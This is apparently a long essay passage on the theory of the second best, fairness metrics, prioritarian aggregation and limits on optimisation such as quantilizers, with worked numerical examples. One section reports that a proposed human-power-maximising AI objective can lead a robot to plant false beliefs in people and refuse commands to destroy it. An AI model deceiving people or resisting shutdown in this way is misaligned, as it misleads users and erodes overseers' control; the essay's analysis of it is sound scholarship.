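Suppose one company sells all the paint in a region. At a price of $p$ dollars, customers buy $10 - p$ thousand tins a year. Each tin costs $2 to make and does $4 of damage to people living near the factory. In an efficient economy, competition would push prices down to companies' costs, and companies would pay for the damage they caused. Paint would then cost $6, and customers would buy 4,000 tins. This company ignores the damage and has no competitors, but the price that maximises its profit also happens to be $6.

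Breaking up the monopoly or charging for pollution reduces the net benefit to everyone together if the regulator does only one of them. If the regulator breaks up the monopoly without charging for pollution, the price falls to $2 and sales double. The damage to the neighbours also doubles, from $16,000 to $32,000 a year, and the net benefit falls from $8,000 to zero. If the regulator instead charges for pollution and leaves the monopoly alone, the price rises to $8 and the net benefit falls to $6,000.

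The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956, known as the theory of the second best. As Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains it, an economy chooses amounts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ of $n$ goods to maximise welfare $F$, subject to a production limit $G = 0$. At the optimum, every good $i$ satisfies

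$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n}$$

where the subscripts mark partial derivatives. The left side is how much of good $n$ would make up for losing one unit of good $i$. The right side is how much more of good $n$ the economy could produce by making one unit less of good $i$. If the two sides differed, a change in production would raise welfare.

Now suppose that something keeps the two sides apart for good 1, so that $F_1/F_n = k\,G_1/G_n$ with $k \neq 1$. The best remaining allocation then generally requires

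$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = c_i \, \frac{G_i}{G_n}$$

for the other goods as well, where the correction $c_i$ depends on how good $i$ interacts with the distorted pair. The correction equals 1 only in special cases, roughly when each good adds to welfare and uses up resources independently of the others.

### The same exam for everyone

Equal treatment can go wrong in a similar way. Two schools each have 100 applicants to a university with 60 places. If both schools were good, each school's applicants would have entrance exam scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the university would admit everyone above 70, 30 from each school. But the second school teaches so badly that its pupils score 20 points lower than they would have at the first. The exam accurately reflects that they have learned less.

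If the university treats all scores alike, it has to set the cut-off at 60 to fill its places. It then admits 40 applicants from the first school and 20 from the second. Ten people from the second school miss out on places they would have won if the schools had been equally good. Adding 20 points to the second school's scores would give them those places.

| | All scores treated alike | 20 points added for the second school |
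|---|---|---|
| Schools equally good | 0 lose a place | 10 lose a place |
| Second school worse | 10 lose a place | 0 lose a place |

An official might reason that universities in a just society make no such adjustments, and so abolish the adjustment. The university would then meet one more condition of the ideal, but ten people would lose their places.

If the missing 20 points reflect mathematics that the applicants never learned, some of those admitted through the adjustment may fail the first year unless the university teaches it to them. The ten applicants from the first school who lose their places may also feel wronged. Crooked Timber's *The politics of the second-best* (2023) suggests that people with a strong sense of justice tend to side with the victims of a second-best policy even when they accept the case for it.

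*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes a case in which ten people each need five units of a resource, such as food, to survive. If there were 50 units, equal shares would keep everyone alive. With only 40, everyone would get four units and all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

### What the theorem leaves open

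According to Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows only that the second-best option need not resemble the ideal. Philosophers often cite it as showing that the second-best option looks nothing like the ideal. The theorem also applies only to smooth functions of continuous quantities, so it doesn't cover every choice.

Hammerton and Patra adapt two examples from the philosopher David Estlund. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes needs a rub and eye drops. If the pharmacy has run out of one, she should still use the other. Another patient needs pill A for his heart and pill B to control the severe side effects of pill A. If pill B is unavailable, taking pill A alone may be worse than taking nothing. Getting as close as possible to the full prescription works for the first patient because the two remedies act independently.

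Schwarz argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that closeness to an ideal may be a good guide if we measure it in things that are valuable in themselves. When such goods contribute separately to the total, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state is also the closest in value. The exam fits these conditions well. A rule that adds 20 points looks unlike the rule an ideal university would use, but it admits exactly the people an ideal university would have admitted. The official measured closeness by the rule and overlooked its results. Someone who values identical treatment in itself will disagree and count the adjustment as a loss.

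A government often doesn't know how its reforms interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a government in this position should meet the ideal conditions wherever it can. Lipsey replied in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* that, on more realistic assumptions, there is no general presumption in favour of any policy, including keeping things as they are. The regulator in the paint example would therefore have to find out about the pollution before deciding what to do about the monopoly.

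### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory covers the principles that would govern a society in which nearly everyone complied with them and conditions were favourable. Non-ideal theory covers what to do when people don't comply or conditions are bad. Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first because he believed it was the only basis for understanding the more urgent problems of non-ideal theory systematically.

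Rawls also assumed that the members of society were "normal and fully cooperating" (quoted in Lundgard, 2020, *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*) over a complete life. That assumption excludes Owen, who has a profound intellectual disability. Rawls intended to deal with such cases at a later stage, but a designer who builds his principles into software without that stage will leave Owen out.

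In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), the philosopher Charles Mills argued that omissions like this follow a pattern. Ideal theorists leave out domination, exploitation and coercion. Privileged people have experienced little of these, so the resulting picture of society looks roughly right to them, but it omits the main problem of people who have suffered injustice. For example, a theory about an imagined society with no history of slavery needs no principles for compensating the descendants of slaves.

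Other critics object to what happens when governments act on ideal principles. Rawls gave basic liberties priority over reducing economic inequality. Colin Farrelly argues that protecting liberties costs money, so a government that followed this ranking in bad conditions could spend most of its resources making those liberties slightly more secure, even though the same money would do far more good relieving hardship.

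The philosopher Tommie Shelby defends Rawls against Mills, arguing that calling something an injustice presupposes a standard of justice, which ideal theory provides. In *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Hamza King sides with Mills and appeals to Lipsey and Lancaster. He discusses the United States Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, and argues that recruiting more applicants from under-represented groups is not preferable to affirmative action just because it is closer to identical treatment.

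King is right about resemblance, but Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem doesn't refute Shelby. They rank the second-best options with the same function $F$ that picks out the best one. They need a standard to say that one option is better than another, and Shelby thinks ideal theory supplies one.

Sen offers a better reason to doubt that we need ideal theory. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he accepts that we need standards for comparing options but denies that we need to know what a perfect one would be like. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us tell whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. In the exam example, we can see that the adjusted rule is fairer by comparing the two schools, without working out what a perfectly just education system would be.

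### The route to a distant ideal

The philosopher Gerald Gaus took up the image of mountains in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), imagining a landscape where similar societies are neighbours and more just ones are higher up. If the landscape were a single smooth hill, reformers could reach the top by always moving uphill, without a description of the summit. If it were completely jagged, they could learn nothing about a society from its neighbours, so they couldn't plan a route. An ideal is a useful guide only in landscapes between these extremes, where reformers who always move uphill may get stuck on a minor peak.

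Suppose a society rates 50 for justice. One reform would take it to 60, where no further small change would help. Another route passes through societies rated 40 and 30, each lasting a generation, and is supposed to end at 90. If the planners are wrong about the destination, society will stay at 30. Even if we ignore the two generations on the way, the second route has a better expected end point only if the planners are more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

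Gaus doubts that they can have such confidence. We understand societies like our own fairly well, but our predictions become less reliable the more a society differs from ours, and the ideal society probably differs a lot. People who insist on pursuing it may have to give up improvements they can be fairly sure of for one they understand poorly.

The two generations in the valley also suffer for a society they will never live in. Compared with staying at 60, they lose 50 points between them, while every later generation gains 30. A planner who added up the scores would accept that loss if the ideal society lasted just two generations, and almost any suffering if it lasted a thousand.

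In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that someone who believes in a final solution to all human problems will accept any sacrifice to reach it. The sacrifices are certain, but the promised society may never arrive. Berlin also thought the idea of such a solution was incoherent, because genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict, and no society can have all of them in full. He recommended compromises between values and said that the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering.

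### Fairness metrics

A bank or a university may use software to bring its decisions closer to an ideal of fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues that most technical work on fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair world, such as one where race makes no difference to who gets a loan. They then define a metric, usually the size of some gap between groups, and treat it as the distance from that world. Finally, they adjust the algorithm to shrink the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible.

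Such metrics miss some injustices. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who refuses parole to everyone. Every group fares equally badly, so the gap is zero, but the judge has still wronged people who deserved parole. The metrics will also fail to detect an employer who marks down heavier workers if weight is not one of the protected categories.

A metric also does not distinguish between gaps with different causes. In American universities, Asian students are over-represented relative to white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are under-represented partly because of such a history. Both gaps violate demographic parity, the requirement that groups succeed at equal rates. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that one must know how each gap arose to decide what to do about it.

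Closing a gap can harm some of the people it is meant to help. Lipton and two co-authors showed this in 2018 with real data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. They studied algorithms that had to achieve demographic parity between men and women without considering gender directly. Such an algorithm used subfield as a clue to gender. It favoured applicants in fields that women often choose, such as human–computer interaction, and penalised applicants, including women, in fields dominated by men, such as machine learning.

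Here is an invented version with 40 places:

| Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 women in human–computer interaction | 3 | 12 |
| 10 men in human–computer interaction | 1 | 4 |
| 10 women in machine learning | 6 | 4 |
| 50 men in machine learning | 30 | 20 |

Women's chance of admission has risen from 22.5 to 40 per cent, the same as men's. But fewer women enter machine learning, where they were already scarce, and future applicants have a reason to avoid the field.

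### Who should close the gap?

Several well-known theorems prove that an algorithm usually can't satisfy all the popular fairness metrics at once. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Fifty in group A would repay a loan, but only 20 in group B would, perhaps because employers pay them less. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't, so by that standard it treats the groups equally. But it approves 50 people in A and 32 in B, and 80 per cent of the borrowers in A repay, compared with half of those in B.

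To equalise the approval rates, the bank could lend to 18 more people in group B. At least 14 of them would default, because the model has already approved all but four of those who would repay. Lending meant to make the model fairer to their group might leave the people who default with debts and damaged credit records.

Fazelpour and Lipton conclude from these theorems that one decision-maker acting alone can't undo every effect of an unjust society. This is narrower than the conclusion some readers draw, that fairness is impossible. The bank controls its own decisions but not its applicants' wages. A metric can detect the gap in lending without showing how much of it is the responsibility of the bank, employers or the government.

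Applying an ideal under imperfect conditions can also make it easier to avoid responsibility. Fazelpour and Lipton criticise the hiring company Pymetrics for claiming, based on a single metric, that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias."

Fazelpour and Lipton propose starting from actual injustices and people's complaints about them. Researchers would look for the causes, work out who has the power and the duty to change them, and study how a remedy affects everyone involved over time, not only how it changes the algorithm's statistics. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Fazelpour and Lipton still use ideals, but as hypotheses about what might solve a problem, which people should revise if the solution fails. The bank might try smaller loans at lower interest for group B, and drop the idea if as many borrowers defaulted as before.

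This approach would probably have prevented the harm to the women in machine learning, because someone would have asked why there were so few of them. But it requires knowledge of causes that a bank may not have when it decides on a loan, and the paper doesn't work through a case from complaint to remedy. Fazelpour and Lipton accept that metrics are useful for finding gaps that deserve investigation.

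Later work keeps a larger role for metrics. Hertweck and colleagues suggest first choosing an ideal distribution for individuals, then checking whether departures from it mainly affect one group. If a benefits office should pay every claimant $500 but underpays one in ten by mistake, it matters whether most of the underpaid are disabled. This check gives the metric a clear purpose, but it doesn't show why the mistakes happen, and it depends on $500 being the right amount for everyone.

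*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also keeps metrics while accepting some of the criticisms. A common definition of fairness requires treating similar people similarly. If the measure of similarity reflects past privilege, as exam scores from unequal schools do, applying the definition can reproduce that privilege. The paper therefore recommends examining the measure, comparing groups as well as individuals, and tracking effects over time. It calls algorithmic fairness necessary but not sufficient for just AI. The bank could never meet this requirement if it meant satisfying every metric.

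In *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, Estrada (2020) extends the criticism from fairness metrics to the whole field of AI ethics. He asks why the field has flourished while the industry it studies has, in his view, behaved no better. He attributes this partly to the range of disciplines researchers come from, which makes it easier to agree that fairness is a virtue than on what it requires in a particular case. He also partly blames funding, since technology companies pay for much of the research and abstract ideals let scholars avoid awkward questions about labour conditions and police contracts. Estrada expects similar problems with ideals such as transparency and accountability.

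His explanation is plausible, but he supports it mainly with his own observations of the field. He doesn't compare abstract research with research on particular harms to see which has changed companies' behaviour more.

### The case for a target

Defenders of ideal theory reply that people who only compare the options in front of them can choose a small improvement that prevents a larger one later. Suppose the council that runs the two schools lets the ten most promising pupils at the second school move to the first each year. Compared with doing nothing, this helps ten pupils right away, but their parents may be the ones who were demanding better teaching. Once those families have left, the second school may never improve.

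A. John Simmons argued in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that we should judge such reforms by whether they lead towards full justice. A reform that achieves less justice now may therefore be a better choice than one that achieves more, if only the first leads towards that goal. He also requires each step to be morally permissible and likely to succeed, which rules out many of the sacrifices Berlin feared. Gaus's doubt still applies, since the council would have to predict the effects of its policy many years ahead.

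Estlund defends ideals even if nobody will ever live up to them. In *Utopophobia* (2020), he argues that if a society is unjust because its members are selfish, their refusal to change doesn't make it just. He also accepts that approximating an ideal can be a mistake. The two positions are compatible, just as a prescription for two pills can be correct even though taking only one of them is dangerous.

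So the misuse of an ideal doesn't refute it. But a program told to minimise the distance from an ideal will misuse it whenever the conditions interact, unless its designers have allowed for this. Wiens (2016), in *Assessing ideal theories*, similarly concludes about reform in general that the theory of the second best doesn't rule out ideals as targets, but that anyone who proposes one must first investigate causes and compare alternatives.

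Starting from the real world also has dangers. Weinberg points out in *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing* that non-ideal theorists depend on accurate descriptions of society, and that psychologists have found people to be bad at giving them. People tend to favour existing arrangements simply because they exist, and to believe that others get what they deserve. In one experiment, people who watched a video of strangers receiving painful electric shocks formed negative opinions of the strangers. An investigator with the same tendencies might decide that the pupils at the second school were lazy.

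The pupils may not complain if they have never seen a better school, so an investigator who starts from complaints could overlook them. As long as the first school exists, she can instead discover the problem by comparing the two schools, as Sen would recommend. If both schools were equally bad, she would need some idea of a better education than either offers.

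## Giving more weight to the worst off

Designers can keep maximising and still help people who fall short by changing the aggregation rule. Sen's disabled person, B, gets half as much wellbeing as A from any given income, so maximising their total wellbeing gave her only 20 of the 100 units of income. A rule that gives benefits to B extra weight because she is worse off will move income towards her, but a weak version of the rule moves surprisingly little.

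### Priority, maximin and sufficiency

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On the standard interpretation, according to PhilPapers' *priority and prioritarianism*, this depends on how badly off she is in absolute terms over her whole life, whatever other people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines the view with a sum:

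$$W = \sum_i g(u_i)$$

The function $g$ always rises with wellbeing, but more and more slowly, so an extra point of wellbeing adds more to the sum when it goes to someone who has less.

Parfit drew philosophers' attention to this view in a 1991 lecture, where he distinguished it from a belief in equality. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to see something good in lowering A's wellbeing to B's level, even though this helps nobody, whereas a prioritarian sees only a loss.

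Maximin goes further and looks only at the worst-off person:

$$W = \min_i u_i$$

Rawls defended a version of maximin for a society's main institutions, once everyone has basic liberties and fair opportunities. He said he did not intend it for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat students. Designers who build maximin into a tutoring program therefore can't simply cite him in support.

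Sufficientarians think everyone should reach an adequate level. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that if they all did, it wouldn't matter that some had more. One way to write this is to minimise the total shortfall from an adequate level $s$:

$$W = -\sum_i \max(0,\; s - u_i)$$

### How much priority B needs

Economists often give the prioritarian function this form:

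$$g(u) = \frac{u^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much priority the rule gives to people who are worse off. A small benefit to someone with half as much wellbeing counts $2^\gamma$ times as much, so it counts the same at $\gamma = 0$, twice as much at $\gamma = 1$ and eight times as much at $\gamma = 3$. In the special case $\gamma = 1$, the formula uses the natural logarithm of wellbeing. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin.

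Suppose person $i$ gets $k_i\sqrt{x_i}$ units of wellbeing from an income of $x_i$. At the best division, another unit of income must add the same amount to $W$ whoever gets it, so this expression has to be equal for everyone:

$$\frac{d}{dx_i}\, g\big(k_i\sqrt{x_i}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, k_i^{\,1-\gamma}\, x_i^{-(1+\gamma)/2}$$

Solving for income gives

$$x_i \propto k_i^{\,2(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)}$$

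With a conversion rate of 1 for A and ½ for B, the results are:

| $\gamma$ | A's income | B's income | A's wellbeing | B's wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximise the total) | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 11.18 |
| ½ | 61 | 39 | 7.83 | 3.11 | 10.94 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 33 | 67 | 5.77 | 4.08 | 9.86 |
| Maximin | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

A mildly prioritarian rule still gives B, the disabled person, less than half of the income. When the two have equal incomes, B has half as much wellbeing as A and gains half as much from the next unit. Her gains have to count double to make up for being smaller, and they don't count double until $\gamma$ reaches 1. Going all the way to maximin doubles B's wellbeing and lowers the total by a fifth.

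Ana needs even stronger priority. She starts level with her classmates, so at first her points count no more than theirs. Once they have reached 90 and she is still at 50, a point for her counts $1.8^\gamma$ times as much, but they learn four times as fast, so the program gives her no hours unless $\gamma$ is above about 2.4. At $\gamma = 3$ she gets about 4 of the 40 hours.

### Setting the adequate level

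If the adequate level is 4, A needs 16 units of income and B needs 64. Both can have enough, and the formula doesn't determine who gets the remaining 20 units. Above 4.47, there isn't enough income for both. Minimising the total shortfall then means bringing A up to the level first, because he gains faster:

| Adequate level | A's income | B's income | B's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.47 | 20 | 80 | 4.47 |
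| 6 | 36 | 64 | 4 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 | 3 |
| 8.94 or higher | 80 | 20 | 2.24 |

B gets less as the standard becomes more ambitious. Once the standard reaches 8.94, the division is the same as under a rule that maximises total wellbeing. Frankfurt's own standard was more modest, since he thought people had enough money if they were content with what they had or could reasonably be. Designers could also square the shortfalls, which would favour whoever is furthest below the standard.

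### Large costs for tiny gains

Suppose B's conversion rate is 0.01 instead of ½. With equal incomes, A's wellbeing is 7.07 and B's is 0.07. Maximin gives B 99.99 of the 100 units of income, which raises her wellbeing by 0.03 to 0.10 and lowers A's by almost 7, also to 0.10.

A prioritarian can avoid this by choosing a lower $\gamma$, but at such a low conversion rate B's income is very sensitive to the choice. She gets about 4 units at $\gamma = ½$, 50 at $\gamma = 1$ and 99 at $\gamma = 3$. Probably no one knows the right strength of priority precisely enough to determine how much she should get.

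Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection is another way to protect A. It compares people's complaints one at a time. The strength of a complaint depends partly on how much the person would lose compared with the alternative and on how badly off she would be. A would lose nearly 7 units under maximin, while B would lose 0.03 under equal incomes, so the test favours equal incomes even though B is worse off.

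With the original conversion rate of ½, the test is less decisive. In a move from the utilitarian division to equal incomes, A loses 1.87 and B gains 1.30. B's gain is smaller, but she is much worse off, and someone still has to judge how far that strengthens her complaint, which is much the same judgement as choosing $\gamma$.

The test differs more sharply from a sum when many people are involved. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Their disappointments might add up to more than his pain, but no single viewer has a complaint comparable to his, so Scanlon concludes that we must rescue him.

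Many people agree about the technician but disagree about whether to save one person's life or prevent a million people from being paralysed. Scanlon considered letting numbers count when the smaller harms are nearly as serious as the larger one, but that requires deciding how close is close enough. The test would also be awkward to program, because a complaint depends on the available alternatives, so designers can't use a formula that scores each outcome separately.

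Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected in 2009 that prioritarians go wrong even when only one person is affected. Suppose one treatment gives a patient an equal chance of a wellbeing of 100 or 36, which averages 68, and another guarantees 66. A prioritarian program with $\gamma = ½$ that applies $g$ to each possible outcome will choose the guaranteed 66. This would protect the worse-off person if the 100 and the 36 belonged to two different people, but here it lowers the patient's average wellbeing without helping anyone else. Prioritarians can avoid this by applying $g$ to each person's average wellbeing across the possible outcomes, but they then give no extra weight to whoever turns out to be unlucky.

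### Whose wellbeing is lower?

Designers have to compare how much people gain to maximise a total, and how well off people are to apply maximin. The prioritarian formula requires both comparisons and a zero point for wellbeing. If we add 10 to both A's and B's wellbeing, their gains and the gap between them stay the same, and so do the divisions under maximin and the total. But under the prioritarian formula at $\gamma = 1$, B's income falls from 50 to about 33, because her disadvantage is now proportionally smaller.

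Comparing how well different groups are served is even harder when the scores come from people's choices. MaxMin-RLHF, a chatbot training method that tries to raise the reward of the worst-served group, needs a convention for deciding which group that is. Distributionally robust optimisation compares errors instead. Errors are easier to observe, but the same error may matter more to some people than to others.

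### What people can do and be

Lundgard divides a principle of justice into a measure, which specifies what people should receive, and a rule, which specifies how to distribute it. Rawls's measure is primary goods, which include income, wealth, rights, liberties and opportunities. If A and B have equal rights and 50 units of income each, they are equally well off by this measure, and maximin gives B nothing extra for her disability. She gets 80 units in the table only because the measure there is wellbeing.

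Sen made this objection to Rawls in the same 1979 lecture in which he criticised utilitarianism. He proposed comparing people's capabilities instead, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as moving about, being well nourished and taking part in community life. Someone who can't leave her house lacks a capability even if her income is average and she has learned not to mind. Someone who is fasting has the capability to be well nourished, which a starving person lacks, although both go hungry.

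Nussbaum developed the capability approach into a list of central capabilities, and argued that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold in each. This is a form of sufficientarianism with a separate threshold for each capability, so a high income can't make up for being unable to move about. Sen prefers to leave the choice and weighting of capabilities to public discussion. Lundgard suggests that designers of machine-learning systems could similarly choose capabilities through a democratic process that includes the people affected.

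Rawls's defenders can reply that officials and citizens can check a person's income more easily than her capabilities. The capability approach also leaves open what to do about someone who will stay below a threshold no matter how much anyone spends. Under this approach, a government would consider whether B needs a wheelchair, a ramp or a carer, which a single conversion rate doesn't show, but it would still need a rule for how much of A's income to use to help B.

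### An AI system that maximises human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for AI systems that resembles a measure of capability. Their robot does not try to learn what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals a person might have, each a set of possible states of the world. For each goal it estimates the probability $V$ that she would attain it, allowing for her mistakes, her habits and what she expects others to do. It then calculates

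$$X = \sum_{\text{goals}} V^{\zeta}, \qquad U = -\Big(\sum_{\text{people}} X^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

$X$ is roughly the number of goals within her reach, and its logarithm to base 2 is her power in bits, so one more bit doubles her options. Setting $\zeta$ to 2 rewards reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives $X = 2$, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, gives $X = 1$. The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the robot favours people with little power, and $\eta$ discourages it from sacrificing power at one time for power at another. The robot maximises $U$ over time only softly. It usually picks actions that score well but doesn't always pick the best.

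With $\xi = 1$, the value used in the paper, each person contributes $-1/X$ to the sum. This is the prioritarian formula with $\gamma = 2$ and $X$ in place of wellbeing. It protects a person's last choice to some extent. If two people have two options each, the sum of $1/X$ is 1. Leaving one of them with a single option raises the sum above 1, however much the other gains, so the robot has no reason to do it.

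Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms and prove a limit on this protection. At $\xi = 1$, the protection holds only against gains to one other person. If two others each go from two options to eight while the first person goes from two to one, leaving her no choice, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so the change counts as an improvement. Protection against gains to $n$ others requires $2^\xi - 1 \ge n$. For a population of eight billion, $\xi$ would have to be about 33, and the rule would be close to maximin.

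Most of the evidence about the robot's behaviour comes from small cases that Heitzig and Potham analyse mathematically. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. It offers 18 options to someone who would choose correctly between two options 95 per cent of the time, but only 2 to someone who would do so 73 per cent of the time. This avoids overwhelming people, but someone whose abilities the robot underestimates would get fewer choices than she could use. Owen, whose preferences are hard to read, would be at particular risk of this.

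When a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before acting in the 2025 version of the example and once in the 2026 version. It usually lets people pause it but not destroy it, since destroying it would end its help permanently. It may also give people false beliefs about each other. In one example, two people do best overall if both cooperate, but each would rather defect if the other cooperates. The robot can make each expect the other to defect, so that both cooperate. Each then has a 75 per cent chance of reaching their goals, instead of 100 per cent for one and 33 per cent for the other.

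An objective meant to preserve people's power can favour deceiving them and refusing some of their commands. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this but aren't sure it is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases people's power as the two measure it. People who mind being deceived may reasonably think the measure leaves something out.

The 2025 paper also includes a simulation with one person behind a locked door. In all five runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because the simulation had only one person, it couldn't test how the robot treats people with unequal power. The 2026 paper reports no experiments.

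### People whose power is hard to raise

Heitzig and Potham analyse how the robot would divide resources between two people, assuming that both convert resources into power in the same way. The robot splits the resources equally if each unit adds the same number of bits of power, but gives everything to one person if returns increase steeply enough, despite its aversion to inequality.

The formula also applies to people who gain different amounts of power from the same resources. Suppose A gains 1 bit of power from each unit the robot gives them, and B gains 0.1 bits. Both start with only one option, or 0 bits. With $\xi = 1$, B gets nothing until A has ten options, which takes about 3.3 units. If the robot has only 3 units to give, A gets them all. If it has 10, B gets about 6.1 of them and ends up with 0.6 bits of power, while A has 3.9.

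The objective therefore gives B nothing when resources are scarce, although it favours her when they are plentiful. The protection for a person's last choice doesn't help her, because she has no choice to lose. Raising $\xi$ to 10 would let her start receiving resources considerably sooner, once A had received a third of a unit.

Later experiments show that helping one person can reduce the influence of people outside the objective. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's influence over what happened next in small simulated grids. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, a bystander ended up with less influence than if the assistant had acted at random. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because the user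 never needed to go there.

Yang and colleagues then tried maximising the sum of the two people's influence. Across 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the new one increased her influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum gave neither person extra weight for being worse off, so the experiment tested the effect of including the bystander in the objective without giving her priority.

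### When the score is wrong

All these rules assume that each person's score measures what is good for her. If it doesn't, giving her more weight can make things worse. Suppose Owen's care home measures flourishing by how calm residents are, and he scores 40 while the others score 80. At $\gamma = 3$, a point of calm for Owen counts eight times as much as a point for anyone else, so the system would concentrate on keeping him quiet.

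A count of attainable goals can also mislead. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a pill puts a person into a permanent coma. With typical settings, a robot that gives weight to her future power will give her the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any step is below about one in a million. That seems sensible for a coma, but a woman who enters a convent for life also gives up most of her options permanently, and she may have good reasons. The robot would count her decision as a loss of power and might try to prevent it.

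Nell would have a similar problem if a program scored people's lives by how their fully informed selves would rate them. The informed Nell rates the post round at 2 out of 10, which might well be the lowest score in town. Under maximin, the program would start its retraining campaign with her.

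## Limiting how hard a system optimises

Giving Nell's low score more weight only makes the system pursue a mistaken objective harder in her case. Designers who don't fully trust their objective can instead leave it as it is and limit how hard the system optimises it.

### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level instead of searching for the best one. If the tutoring program only had to bring Ana's class to an average of 77, it could give her any whole number of hours from 0 to 8 and divide the rest equally among her classmates. The equal split, which gives Ana 8 hours and the class an average of 77.2, would become acceptable, but the original plan, which gives her none, would still be acceptable too.

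Satisficing helps most when maximising would pass someone over for a trivial gain. When Ana gained 3.9 points an hour and her classmates gained 4, splitting the hours equally lowered the class average by only 0.16 of a point. A designer who asked for an average of 81.8 instead of the maximum of 82 would allow the equal split. But that target would not make the program favour the equal split over other acceptable plans. If the program takes the first acceptable plan it finds, Ana's hours depend on the order in which it searches.

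A satisficer might also end up maximising. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post about work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, points out that building a maximiser can be an extremely effective way to reach a target.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution that gives each action a probability, such as how likely a human would be to take it. The system ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks at random from that fraction. With $q = 1$, it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks, it comes closer to a maximiser that can only choose actions found in the base distribution.

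Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction and scaling up the rest can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

So the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times its level in the base. The bound holds even if the designers don't know what $c$ is, which makes it attractive when they have left something out of the objective.

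Suppose a program has to improve Nell's life by her fully informed self's standards, and its base consists of the weekly plans that human assistants would draw up for her. If one plan in 10,000 starts a campaign to get her out of the post office, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will start one at most 1 per cent of the time, whereas a maximiser would start one straight away. But if 2 per cent of the plans start a campaign, the formula gives a limit of 200 per cent, which rules nothing out. Those plans score highest, so they can fill the entire top 1 per cent that the quantilizer picks from.

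| How often the harm occurs in the base | Limit at $q = 0.5$ | Limit at $q = 0.1$ | Limit at $q = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2% | 4% | 20% | None |
| 30% | 60% | None | None |

Even if a harm's probability is kept low for each choice, the harm can become likely over many choices. At a 1 per cent chance each week, Nell has a 41 per cent chance of facing at least one campaign within a year. If a harmful plan takes several steps and the program quantilizes each separately, the increases in probability multiply, so three steps at $q = 0.1$ can make the sequence 1,000 times as likely as in the base. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

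### Neglect that is already common

A quantilizer gives Nell some protection, because people rarely take over each other's lives as the program would take over hers. It gives less protection against neglect, which is much more common. Suppose teachers give a slow learner like Ana no extra tuition in 30 per cent of terms, and the class average is highest in those terms. Any quantilizer with $q$ at 0.3 or below may then give Ana no extra tuition in any term, although most teachers would have given her some.

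The same can happen to a minority's preferences. In the earlier RLHF example, the chatbot originally gave warm and brief replies equally often, and the reward model scored the warm ones higher. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ keeps the higher-scoring half, which is all warm, so the brief replies disappear. Ordinary RLHF with a penalty of $\beta = 1$ would have kept them in a fifth of conversations.

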